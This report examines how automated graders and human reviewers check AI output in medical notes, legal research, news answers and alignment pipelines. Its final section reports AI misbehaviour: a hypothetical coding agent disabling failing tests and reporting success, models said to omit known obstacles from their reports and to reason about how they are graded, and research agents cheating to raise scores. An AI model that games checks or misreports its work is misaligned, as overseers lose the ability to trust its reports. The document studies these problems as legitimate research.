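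VeriFact doesn't check for omissions, and it treats everything in the record as true, including a wrong diagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note. Even after someone corrects the diagnosis, VeriFact can retrieve the old note. When a patient is new to the hospital, the record is short, so VeriFact labels many true statements "not addressed".

Checking claims against the record also doesn't establish whether advice suits the patient. VeriFact can check a claim that someone has healthy kidneys, but the record may not contain the judgement needed to decide whether that person should take ibuprofen.

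### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests the quality of medical advice. Unlike a precision score, it can penalise omissions, because physicians specify what a good answer should include. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

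When a rubric adds and subtracts points to produce one score, useful advice can offset dangerous advice. Suppose someone who takes blood thinners asks about a headache after a fall. The rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 points for each of four other useful pieces of information, and it deducts 10 for recommending aspirin, which can worsen bleeding. An answer that advises emergency care and includes two of the other pieces scores 20 out of 30. An answer that includes everything useful but also recommends aspirin gets the same score.

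*ClinConsensus* gives no credit on its main measure to an answer that meets fewer than ten of its 30 criteria. This keeps a thin answer from earning partial credit, but an answer can meet the minimum and still contain a dangerous sentence. Preventing that would require a rule that certain errors fail an answer regardless of its other merits.

After building HealthBench, OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its decisions with physicians' judgments of whether answers met the criteria. This test can't show whether the criteria are complete or weighted correctly. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench's physicians chose criteria and points without a stated basis in medical evidence, and proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines. Guidelines would make the choices easier to trace, though they can't anticipate every patient.

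By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on HealthBench than physicians' own answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't usually write chatbot-style answers to medical questions. A doctor who would normally examine the patient first may lose points for what a single written reply leaves out. The result is good evidence that the models write thorough replies, but weaker evidence that they would treat patients better than doctors would.

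*HealthBench Professional*, a newer test, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as discussing a case, drafting documents or researching a treatment. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each of its 525 cases. OpenAI chose the cases partly because its models at the time did poorly on them. That choice can exaggerate the progress of later models, as can the use of user-flagged conversations in OpenAI's factuality tests.

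#### Long answers

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, even if the extra text is of little use to the reader. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. For an answer of L characters,

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - c \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where c is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The adjustment changes the ranking of models on the original HealthBench:

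| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score but the lowest adjusted score. A developer who looked only at raw scores would have thought it was a small improvement on GPT-5.

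The adjustment removes an easy way to raise the score, but it treats all text alike. A 250-character warning about a drug interaction lowers a HealthBench score by about 1.5 points, as much as 250 characters of filler would, unless the rubric rewards the warning. The right length also depends on the reader. A specialist may want two lines, while a frightened parent may need a full explanation.

#### The noise ceiling and the September correction

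GPT-6 Astra's adjusted HealthBench score is only 0.6 points above GPT-5's, although the models are more than a year apart. On HealthBench Professional, the adjusted score rose from 46.2 to 64.7 over the same period. OpenAI believes that the original test is approaching a noise ceiling for the best models, the point at which better answers no longer reliably earn higher scores. Disputable criteria and grading mistakes can create such a ceiling. OpenAI recommends the Professional version because gains on it have predicted gains on the company's other tests much better.

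If the highest achievable score is near 58 out of 100, the missing 42 points don't measure how often the model gives bad advice. A hospital couldn't use this scale to set a safe pass mark, and a one-point difference between two models may mean nothing.

On September 22, 2026, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the tests. The corrected adjusted scores are 58.3 on HealthBench and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. The correction notice doesn't give the earlier scores or explain the misconfiguration, so readers can't tell from it how much the results changed.

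The mistake matters little if people use the score only to compare models. But if a clinic had used the first results to decide which answers could skip review, it would have relied on a faulty test for almost three weeks.

### The case for automated screening

Careful checking takes more time than clinicians have. The VeriFact labels took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes each. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the 28 claims in a typical machine-written summary of 164 words. A doctor who knew the patient would be faster, but many would still skim. An automated grader isn't affected by fatigue and can check every claim in every note.

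Asgari and colleagues consider human review on this scale too expensive to sustain. They propose that language models screen the notes and clinicians inspect a sample to supervise the screening. The effect on patients depends on whether the models' screening replaces the clinician's reading or adds to it.

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 notes a day. Fifty contain a serious invention, and another 50 have a serious omission. Clinicians catch 60% of each. The grader catches 80% of the inventions and none of the omissions, and someone corrects every error it catches. If the grader and the clinicians miss errors independently, the numbers of faulty notes that remain are as follows:

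| Check | Inventions left | Omissions left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Grader alone | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Both, with clinicians as careful as before | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Both, with clinicians catching only 30% | 7 | 35 | 42 |

The grader is better than the clinicians at catching invented claims, but replacing the clinicians with the grader increases the total by half. Using both gives the best result, provided that clinicians keep reading carefully. If automation bias halves the share of errors the clinicians catch, the hospital ends up slightly worse off than with no grader.

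These figures are invented, and different ones could favour the grader. If the grader also caught half of the omissions, then used alone it would leave 35 faulty notes, fewer than the clinicians. When there is a transcript, software could check for omissions by listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note. It is hard to decide which facts matter, though, because a good note leaves out much of the conversation. A transcript also doesn't contain what the doctor saw but nobody mentioned, such as a rash.

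Some companies already use automated or structured checks on clinical notes. In marketing text published with the paper by Asgari and colleagues, Tortus says its safety framework is part of every deployment and aligned with the clinical risk standards of Britain's National Health Service. The text includes no error counts from real consultations. The studies above also used mock consultations, old records or written questions, and none measured what happened to patients when a grader screened their notes. A hospital would need that evidence before it stopped having clinicians read the notes.

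### Decisions a score can make alone

Developers can use a score to reject a poor design. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list facts before writing, it produced 25 major inventions, up from four with an earlier prompt on the same number of notes. Even a fairly inaccurate grader would probably detect a difference that large, and rejecting the design harms no patient. Choosing between two good prompts is harder and requires clinicians to label omissions and severity as well.

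Software can also use a score to send a draft back for rewriting before a clinician sees it, as Chung and colleagues suggest. A false alarm then uses a little extra computing time. But the software shouldn't keep rewriting until a draft passes. If every version contained a serious error and each had an independent 20% chance of passing, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of the first four passed.

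A grader is also suitable for tasks that don't remove any notes from review. It can put the most suspicious notes at the top of a clinician's list, or raise an alarm when the share of flagged notes suddenly increases after a software update.

The evidence doesn't support using a score in place of a clinician's check to approve a note for the patient's record or to release treatment advice. An unflagged note may still omit an allergy, repeat an old misdiagnosis or recommend a drug the patient can't take. The clinician who signs the note should have seen the patient or be able to consult the full record, and should read the note before looking at the grader's result.

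Before relaxing this rule for low-risk notes, a hospital would have to measure what the grader misses by having clinicians check a random sample of unflagged notes against the full consultation. If they found no serious errors in 300 notes, the true rate could still be about 1%. At 1,000 notes a day, that could mean up to ten serious errors a day.

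## What must people still check in law and journalism?

Lawyers are responsible for the contents of the court filings they sign, and editors are responsible for what they publish. Software can catch some false statements in both fields, but many serious errors involve a real source that doesn't support the claim attached to it.

### Legal research tools

In late 2023 and early 2024, the two largest legal research companies in the United States began selling AI tools that retrieve documents from a legal database and use them to write answers with citations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI.

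*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI on 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

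The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave correct information without citing anything. To test the scoring rules, another person rescored 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the first score on 85.4% of them.

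| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it left most questions without a complete answer. Westlaw's tool had more chances to make a mistake because it wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Retrieval does help, since all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

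These percentages describe products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The types of error are more useful evidence today, because checking that the cited case exists would miss many of them. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's position. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state-owned land as current law and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck the ban down.

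LexisNexis's advertisement could still be true in a narrow sense, since the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that misdescribed cases may be more dangerous than invented ones because they are harder to spot. A reader can catch an invented case by looking it up. To find out that a real case doesn't support a claim, the reader has to read the opinion, separate the court's ruling from the arguments it discusses, and compare the ruling with the claim.

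Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, which left lawyers no citation to check. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case marked as overruled. If so, a lawyer who checked only the citations would miss the sentences most likely to be wrong.

### Fabricated citations in court

In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of similar incidents around the world. The list normally includes a decision only if it finds or implies that someone relied on material an AI system had made up. Most entries involve fake citations.

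The list has grown quickly. The first two counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the fourth from the company Vaquill.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | – |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
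| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in October. The list grew almost twice as fast in 2026 as in the second half of 2025, but the pace was steady during 2026. Better detection may explain part of the earlier acceleration, since judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for citations to fake cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much, because few cases from 2023 and 2024 have come to light.

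These counts can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The list also leaves out errors that no court noticed. Misdescribed cases are probably underrepresented, because an opponent can expose an invented case with a quick search but has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument.

#### What the signature requires

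In US federal civil cases, lawyers' duty to check their filings predates AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. A low hallucination rate for a research company's tool doesn't remove that duty.

By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues, and the bar associations of California, New York and Florida had published guidance on AI use. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result. In June 2025, England's High Court held in *Ayinde* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against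 authoritative sources before relying on them.

A lawyer can truthfully disclose that AI helped write a brief but fail to verify its citations, and so file one full of invented cases. Disclosure may prompt the judge to look more closely, but this moves some of the checking from the lawyer who signed the brief to the court.

### Does the source support the claim?

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures false references separately from claims that the cited sources don't support. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Models must cite a source for every factual claim. Another language model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers.

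For the three subjects with citations, the grader first checks whether the source exists and whether details such as the year and page numbers are correct. It then searches the full text, including PDFs, for passages that support the claim. This is an advantage over SAFE, which uses only the snippets a search engine returns. The programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks whether the software packages and functions in them exist.

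To limit costs, in each subject the researchers ran 100 of the 250 questions with citations and checked up to five claims per answer. The results below are for the research questions.

| Model | Web search | False or missing reference | Content not supported | Real reference, but content not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
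| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |

The grader automatically fails a claim's content when its reference is false, so the last column is the fourth minus the third. Web search removed most false references for both models. It also halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2.

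If software removed every claim with a false reference from Opus 4.5's answers with web search, 93 out of 100 claims would remain, and about 22 of those would still lack support from their source. For GPT-5.2, 94 would remain, and about 45 of those would lack support. A reader who took a working reference as proof would accept these unsupported claims.

The models' choice of sources may explain part of the difference between them. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, which are often available only as PDFs. According to Fan and colleagues, the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. A model could therefore cite the right paper without having read the relevant passage.

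Search helped less with law. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on legal questions fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Averaged over all four subjects, Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest rate in the February 2026 results, at 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 with search at 38.2%. The questions were deliberately difficult, and both companies have since released stronger models.

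Mistakes also carried over within a conversation. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer appeared again later, depending on the model. Seeing the same citation again after a follow-up question therefore doesn't confirm it.

#### How well the grader worked

The researchers tested the grader, which runs on GPT-5-mini, against two postgraduate students. The students independently checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers before judging the claims.

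| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE with the students' consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The grader agreed with people more often on whether a reference was correct than on whether it supported the claim. This was also true in law, where one reviewer checked a sample of 100 claims and agreed with 94% of the grader's decisions about references and 86% of those about content. Agreement may have been higher because the reviewer was judging decisions the grader had already made.

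These are small tests, and the research claims all came from ten answers, so they are not fully independent. The researchers didn't run a similar human check on medical answers. Still, disagreement on about one claim in eight is unlikely to explain the fall in Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims from 84% to 30%. But that much disagreement is far too high for a lawyer who needs to know whether one citation is sound.

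Many disagreements were about how strict to be. The grader rejected a citation to a physics article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. But it accepted a claim that a court opinion about the trademark "Fish-Fri" set out a general rule on puns, which the reviewer rejected because the opinion didn't go that far. Opposing lawyers often argue about whether a summary goes beyond a ruling, so a better search engine won't settle such disagreements.

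### News answers and their sources

Journalists face a similar problem when AI assistants summarise their work. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages.

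The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including outdated facts, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in about three-quarters of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that were false. An assistant can report an event correctly but credit the wrong broadcaster, and a check of the facts alone would pass that answer. The error still matters to the broadcaster, especially if the assistant attributes a false or biased statement to it.

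The participants also had a stake in the results. In the same report, the EBU and BBC argue that publishers should have more control over how AI assistants use their content. The journalists' judgements may still be right, but the findings would be stronger if people outside the news industry repeated the study.

The researchers also published a toolkit that lists the kinds of errors assistants make with news. Software can detect some of the errors EBU and BBC list, such as links to pages that don't exist. Others, including an overconfident tone and breaches of journalistic ethics, require an editor's judgement. When it released the study, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

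### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on new false claims in February 2026. Its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing a fact check, and again after publication.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. One video showed a fire in Glasgow, close to the city's Central Station. Grok described it as Tel Aviv under attack by Iranian missiles. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, but gave the date as October 2024 and linked the video to footage from an Israeli news outlet.

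Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions in its account of the trial, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. The trial also used claims that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating, which makes them harder than ordinary news questions.

Some answers improved once the fact checks were online. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself. But two Gemini models were still wrong about an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

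OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method, which used their developer services instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts without the underlying images or videos. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tested them later.

These objections limit what the trial can show about the apps most people use. Google's retest doesn't settle the matter either, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company. By then, Gemini could find published fact checks that hadn't existed when the reporters first asked.

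### Why breaking news defeats a grader

A grader that searches the web can judge a claim only by what people have already published. Early in a news event, the best evidence may be a witness's memory or a file on a photographer's phone. A true report can then look unsupported because nobody else has confirmed it.

An automated grader can label a false report as supported if it checks the report before a correction is published. Suppose an AI-generated photograph appears at 9 a.m., and by 10 a.m. dozens of accounts and two careless news sites have described it as real. If an assistant repeats the claim, a grader that finds those pages labels it supported. After a fact check appears at 5 p.m., the grader labels the same answer unsupported, although the answer was false both times.

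Counting the sources for a claim doesn't show whether it is true, because 20 articles may all repeat one mistaken post. An AI assistant and the automated grader checking it may also search the same pages and make the same mistake. In Full Fact's trial, one Gemini model's response was right that there were no reports that Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. The response then included a false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing articles that Full Fact described as the sort of fake news it often debunks. A grader that checked only whether the linked pages supported the false claim could have approved it.

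A reporter can obtain evidence that isn't online yet. If a poster claims to come from a local council, the reporter can phone the council. To check a photograph, the reporter can ask for the original file or compare the buildings in the picture with a map. The published result then becomes evidence that assistants and graders can find. Several of the corrected answers in the trial cited Full Fact's own articles, so their accuracy depended on people having already checked the claims.

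Running a grader a week later produces more reliable labels, which is useful for comparing assistants. Those labels come too late for an editor who has to decide within ten minutes whether to publish. If the evidence is insufficient, the editor can wait or state clearly what is unconfirmed.

Full Fact is building a public test, described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, that puts the same questions to several models every day. Full Fact's staff will assess whether the answers are accurate, current, consistent, open about uncertainty and sources, and balanced on democratically important questions. Daily answers could show how long a false claim persists in them after a correction appears. Full Fact planned to publish the first report in mid-October 2026.

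### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses in hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices.

The high-risk list includes systems meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, and systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A research tool that a lawyer uses to prepare a client's brief isn't on the list just because the brief goes to a court. Ordinary news writing isn't on the list.

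Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

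Article 14 doesn't generally require someone to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A court could therefore give a judge the power to override a legal summary without ensuring that the judge reads the cases behind it. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since reviewers in Google DeepMind's experiments relied too much on a grader's verdict even after being warned.

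Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply to the listed uses, including those in courts, from August 2, 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Lawyers' professional duties don't depend on that date.

Article 50 is more relevant to journalism. It requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The requirement doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives publishers a legal reason to keep an editor involved, although Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

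### What software can check

Checks are easiest to automate when they compare a text with a complete and reliable record. Human judgement is needed to interpret a source or decide whether it is relevant.

| Question | What software can do | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Match its name, number, court and date with a legal database | Whether a near match is a typing error or an invention |
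| Is the quotation accurate? | Compare it word for word with the source | Whether the missing context changes its meaning |
| Is the case still good law? | Flag later decisions that overruled or criticised it | Whether those decisions affect the point at issue |
| Does the case support the argument? | Find passages that seem relevant | Whether the court actually ruled on the point, and whether the facts are close enough |
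| Does the news source support the report? | Open the link and find the passage | Whether the source was in a position to know |
| Is the photograph authentic? | Search for earlier copies and signs of editing | Where and when someone took it, if the search is inconclusive |

Charlotin also offers Pelaikan, an automated reference checker that looks for hallucinations before a lawyer files a document. Such a check costs little compared with a sanction, so there is good reason to run one on every filing. Its reliability depends on the database it uses. HalluHard's grader rejected the reference for a real federal appeals decision because its web search couldn't confirm the page number. A case may be real even when a search fails to confirm it, so a failed search is a reason to look further.

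An answer can also be wrong when the case it cites exists. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool named a real case that a different judge had decided. Checking that the case exists would not reveal that the answer was wrong about who wrote the opinion.

Checking each sentence misses omissions, as it does with medical notes. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must tell the court about directly opposing authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side hasn't disclosed it. A brief can cite only real cases, describe each one correctly and still break this rule. A news article can be accurate in every sentence but omit a reply from the person it accuses. Software can search for opposing cases or missing replies, but someone who knows the dispute has to decide whether the omission matters.

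A law firm or newsroom can save time by running the automated checks first and asking the writer to attach the supporting passage to each important claim. The reviewer can then start with that passage and read as much of the surrounding source as the claim requires. One line may be enough to confirm a date, but to confirm the holding of a case, the reviewer may have to read the whole opinion and any later decision that changed it.

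## Do alignment pipelines rely too much on automated graders?

An alignment pipeline is the series of training and testing steps a developer uses to make a model behave as intended. Most of these steps use automated graders, from setting rewards in training to producing the figures that support a decision to release the model. Developers can't have people read millions of answers, so people only spot-check the graders' scores. The dispute is about how much can safely depend on those scores.

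### The case for relying on graders

The simplest argument for automated graders is that only they can check every task in a large evaluation. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. At ten minutes per task, reading the results would take one person over four years of full-time work. A random sample of 400 tasks is enough to estimate how often a common problem occurs. But if a model did something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a sample that size would miss it 96% of the time.

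Wen, Qiu and colleagues also argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has more promising directions than people to work on them. They had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels, for about $18,000. Carlsmith adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligent AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that people are slow. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) reply in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

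Automated graders can also be more accurate than hurried people, as Google DeepMind's grader was in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. But the crowd workers' majority vote beat the grader on the sentences where it was least confident, so a grader's higher average accuracy doesn't make human review unnecessary.

Training models to win human approval is also risky. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models this way, and the models got better at convincing reviewers that wrong answers were correct. But models also exploit automated rewards, and a training run can test far more answers on an automated grader than on a person.

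Supporters of automated grading expect graders to improve as the underlying models do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for this from a test in which Qwen models of different sizes judged other models' answers. The same difference in true accuracy changed the largest Qwen model's scores about twice as much as the smallest model's. But the systems being graded are improving too, and Dorner and colleagues proved that a grader saves little human labelling unless it is clearly more accurate than the system it grades.

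### Shared mistakes

Two graders that agree can both be wrong, and their agreement is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each mislabels 10% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of claims, and 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If they share half of their mistakes, they agree more often, on 90% of claims, but 5.6% of the agreed labels are wrong.

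Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced a match a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

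Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure is called CAPA:

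$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that probability would be if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on 65.3% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42.

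The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The bias extended to similar models from other companies, so excluding the judge from the models being compared doesn't remove it.

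Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This weakens the argument that better models will make better graders, because a more accurate grader may still miss the same errors as the model it checks. Similarity also matters when one model is trained on another's labels. In tests on 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more from the weaker one's labels on tasks where their mistakes differed.

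This evidence has limits. The judges in both studies relied on information from their training, whereas a grader given the right source can correct an error it shares with the model it checks. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which would mark two models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about developers combining many results into one judgement that a model is safe. AI research agents share weights and training data, and their studies share methods and assumptions. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the misses are independent, all five tests will miss it in one case in 100,000. If there is a 5% chance of a blind spot that affects all five, they will all miss it in at least one case in 20. Rechecking each test separately would not reveal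 the problem, because each could still have its reported 10% miss rate. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share biases too, so replacing the agents with people would not make the evidence independent.

### Labels made with a grader's help

Human labels can expose shared mistakes only if people choose the labels independently. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 looked far more accurate when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

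When reviewers see a grader's verdicts before checking claims themselves, the grader's errors can carry over to the next grader in the pipeline. Suppose a grader approves 100 false claims. Reviewers working alone catch 80 of them, but reviewers who see the verdicts first catch only 40. In the second case, the grader appears to have approved only 40 false claims, and the other 60 enter the reference labels as true. If the developer uses those labels to train and test a new grader, it learns to approve the same 60 claims, and the test scores those approvals as correct.

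Huang and colleagues found that specialists labelled claims more accurately after seeing a grader's evidence, which gives some support to assisted labelling, but these specialists had already recorded their own verdicts. To get both the accuracy of assisted labels and the independence of unassisted ones, a developer can use the revised labels for training, then test the grader on a separate set that people labelled without help.

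### Accurate but misleading

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a coding agent can't get three of a program's 40 tests to pass, so it disables them and reports that all 37 tests it ran passed. A factuality grader would give the report full marks, even though anyone reading it would wrongly think the program worked.

Factuality depends on whether a claim matches the evidence, whereas honesty depends on whether the speaker tries to give a true picture of what it knows. A model that repeats an outdated fact in good faith is therefore being honest, even though it is wrong. The coding agent's report is dishonest despite being accurate.

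The problem also occurs in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A check of the claims in such a report could miss this change completely.

Developers can respond by measuring honesty separately, as OpenAI did here. A grader that can read the agent's work log could detect the three disabled tests. This answers the objection for omissions developers have thought to test for. For other omissions, someone has to notice that the score no longer reflects what it was intended to measure. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this has happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes the model as very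 good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, based partly on other users' reactions.

Having people read everything also has limits. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects that AI agents carried out at Arcadia Impact. The agents' scores often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve, and some agents cheated blatantly when told to raise a score. But each project produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often formed the wrong impression.

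OpenAI's 2026 system cards report that models sometimes reason about how they will be graded. A good result may therefore reflect how a model behaves when tested rather than in ordinary use. Human grading has the same problem if the model can tell it is being tested.

### A test on ten measurable failures

In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic published two studies that bear directly on this dispute. In one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known problems in small open models. Deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty were separate problems on the list, each with its own benchmarks.

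Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, receive a score and try again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

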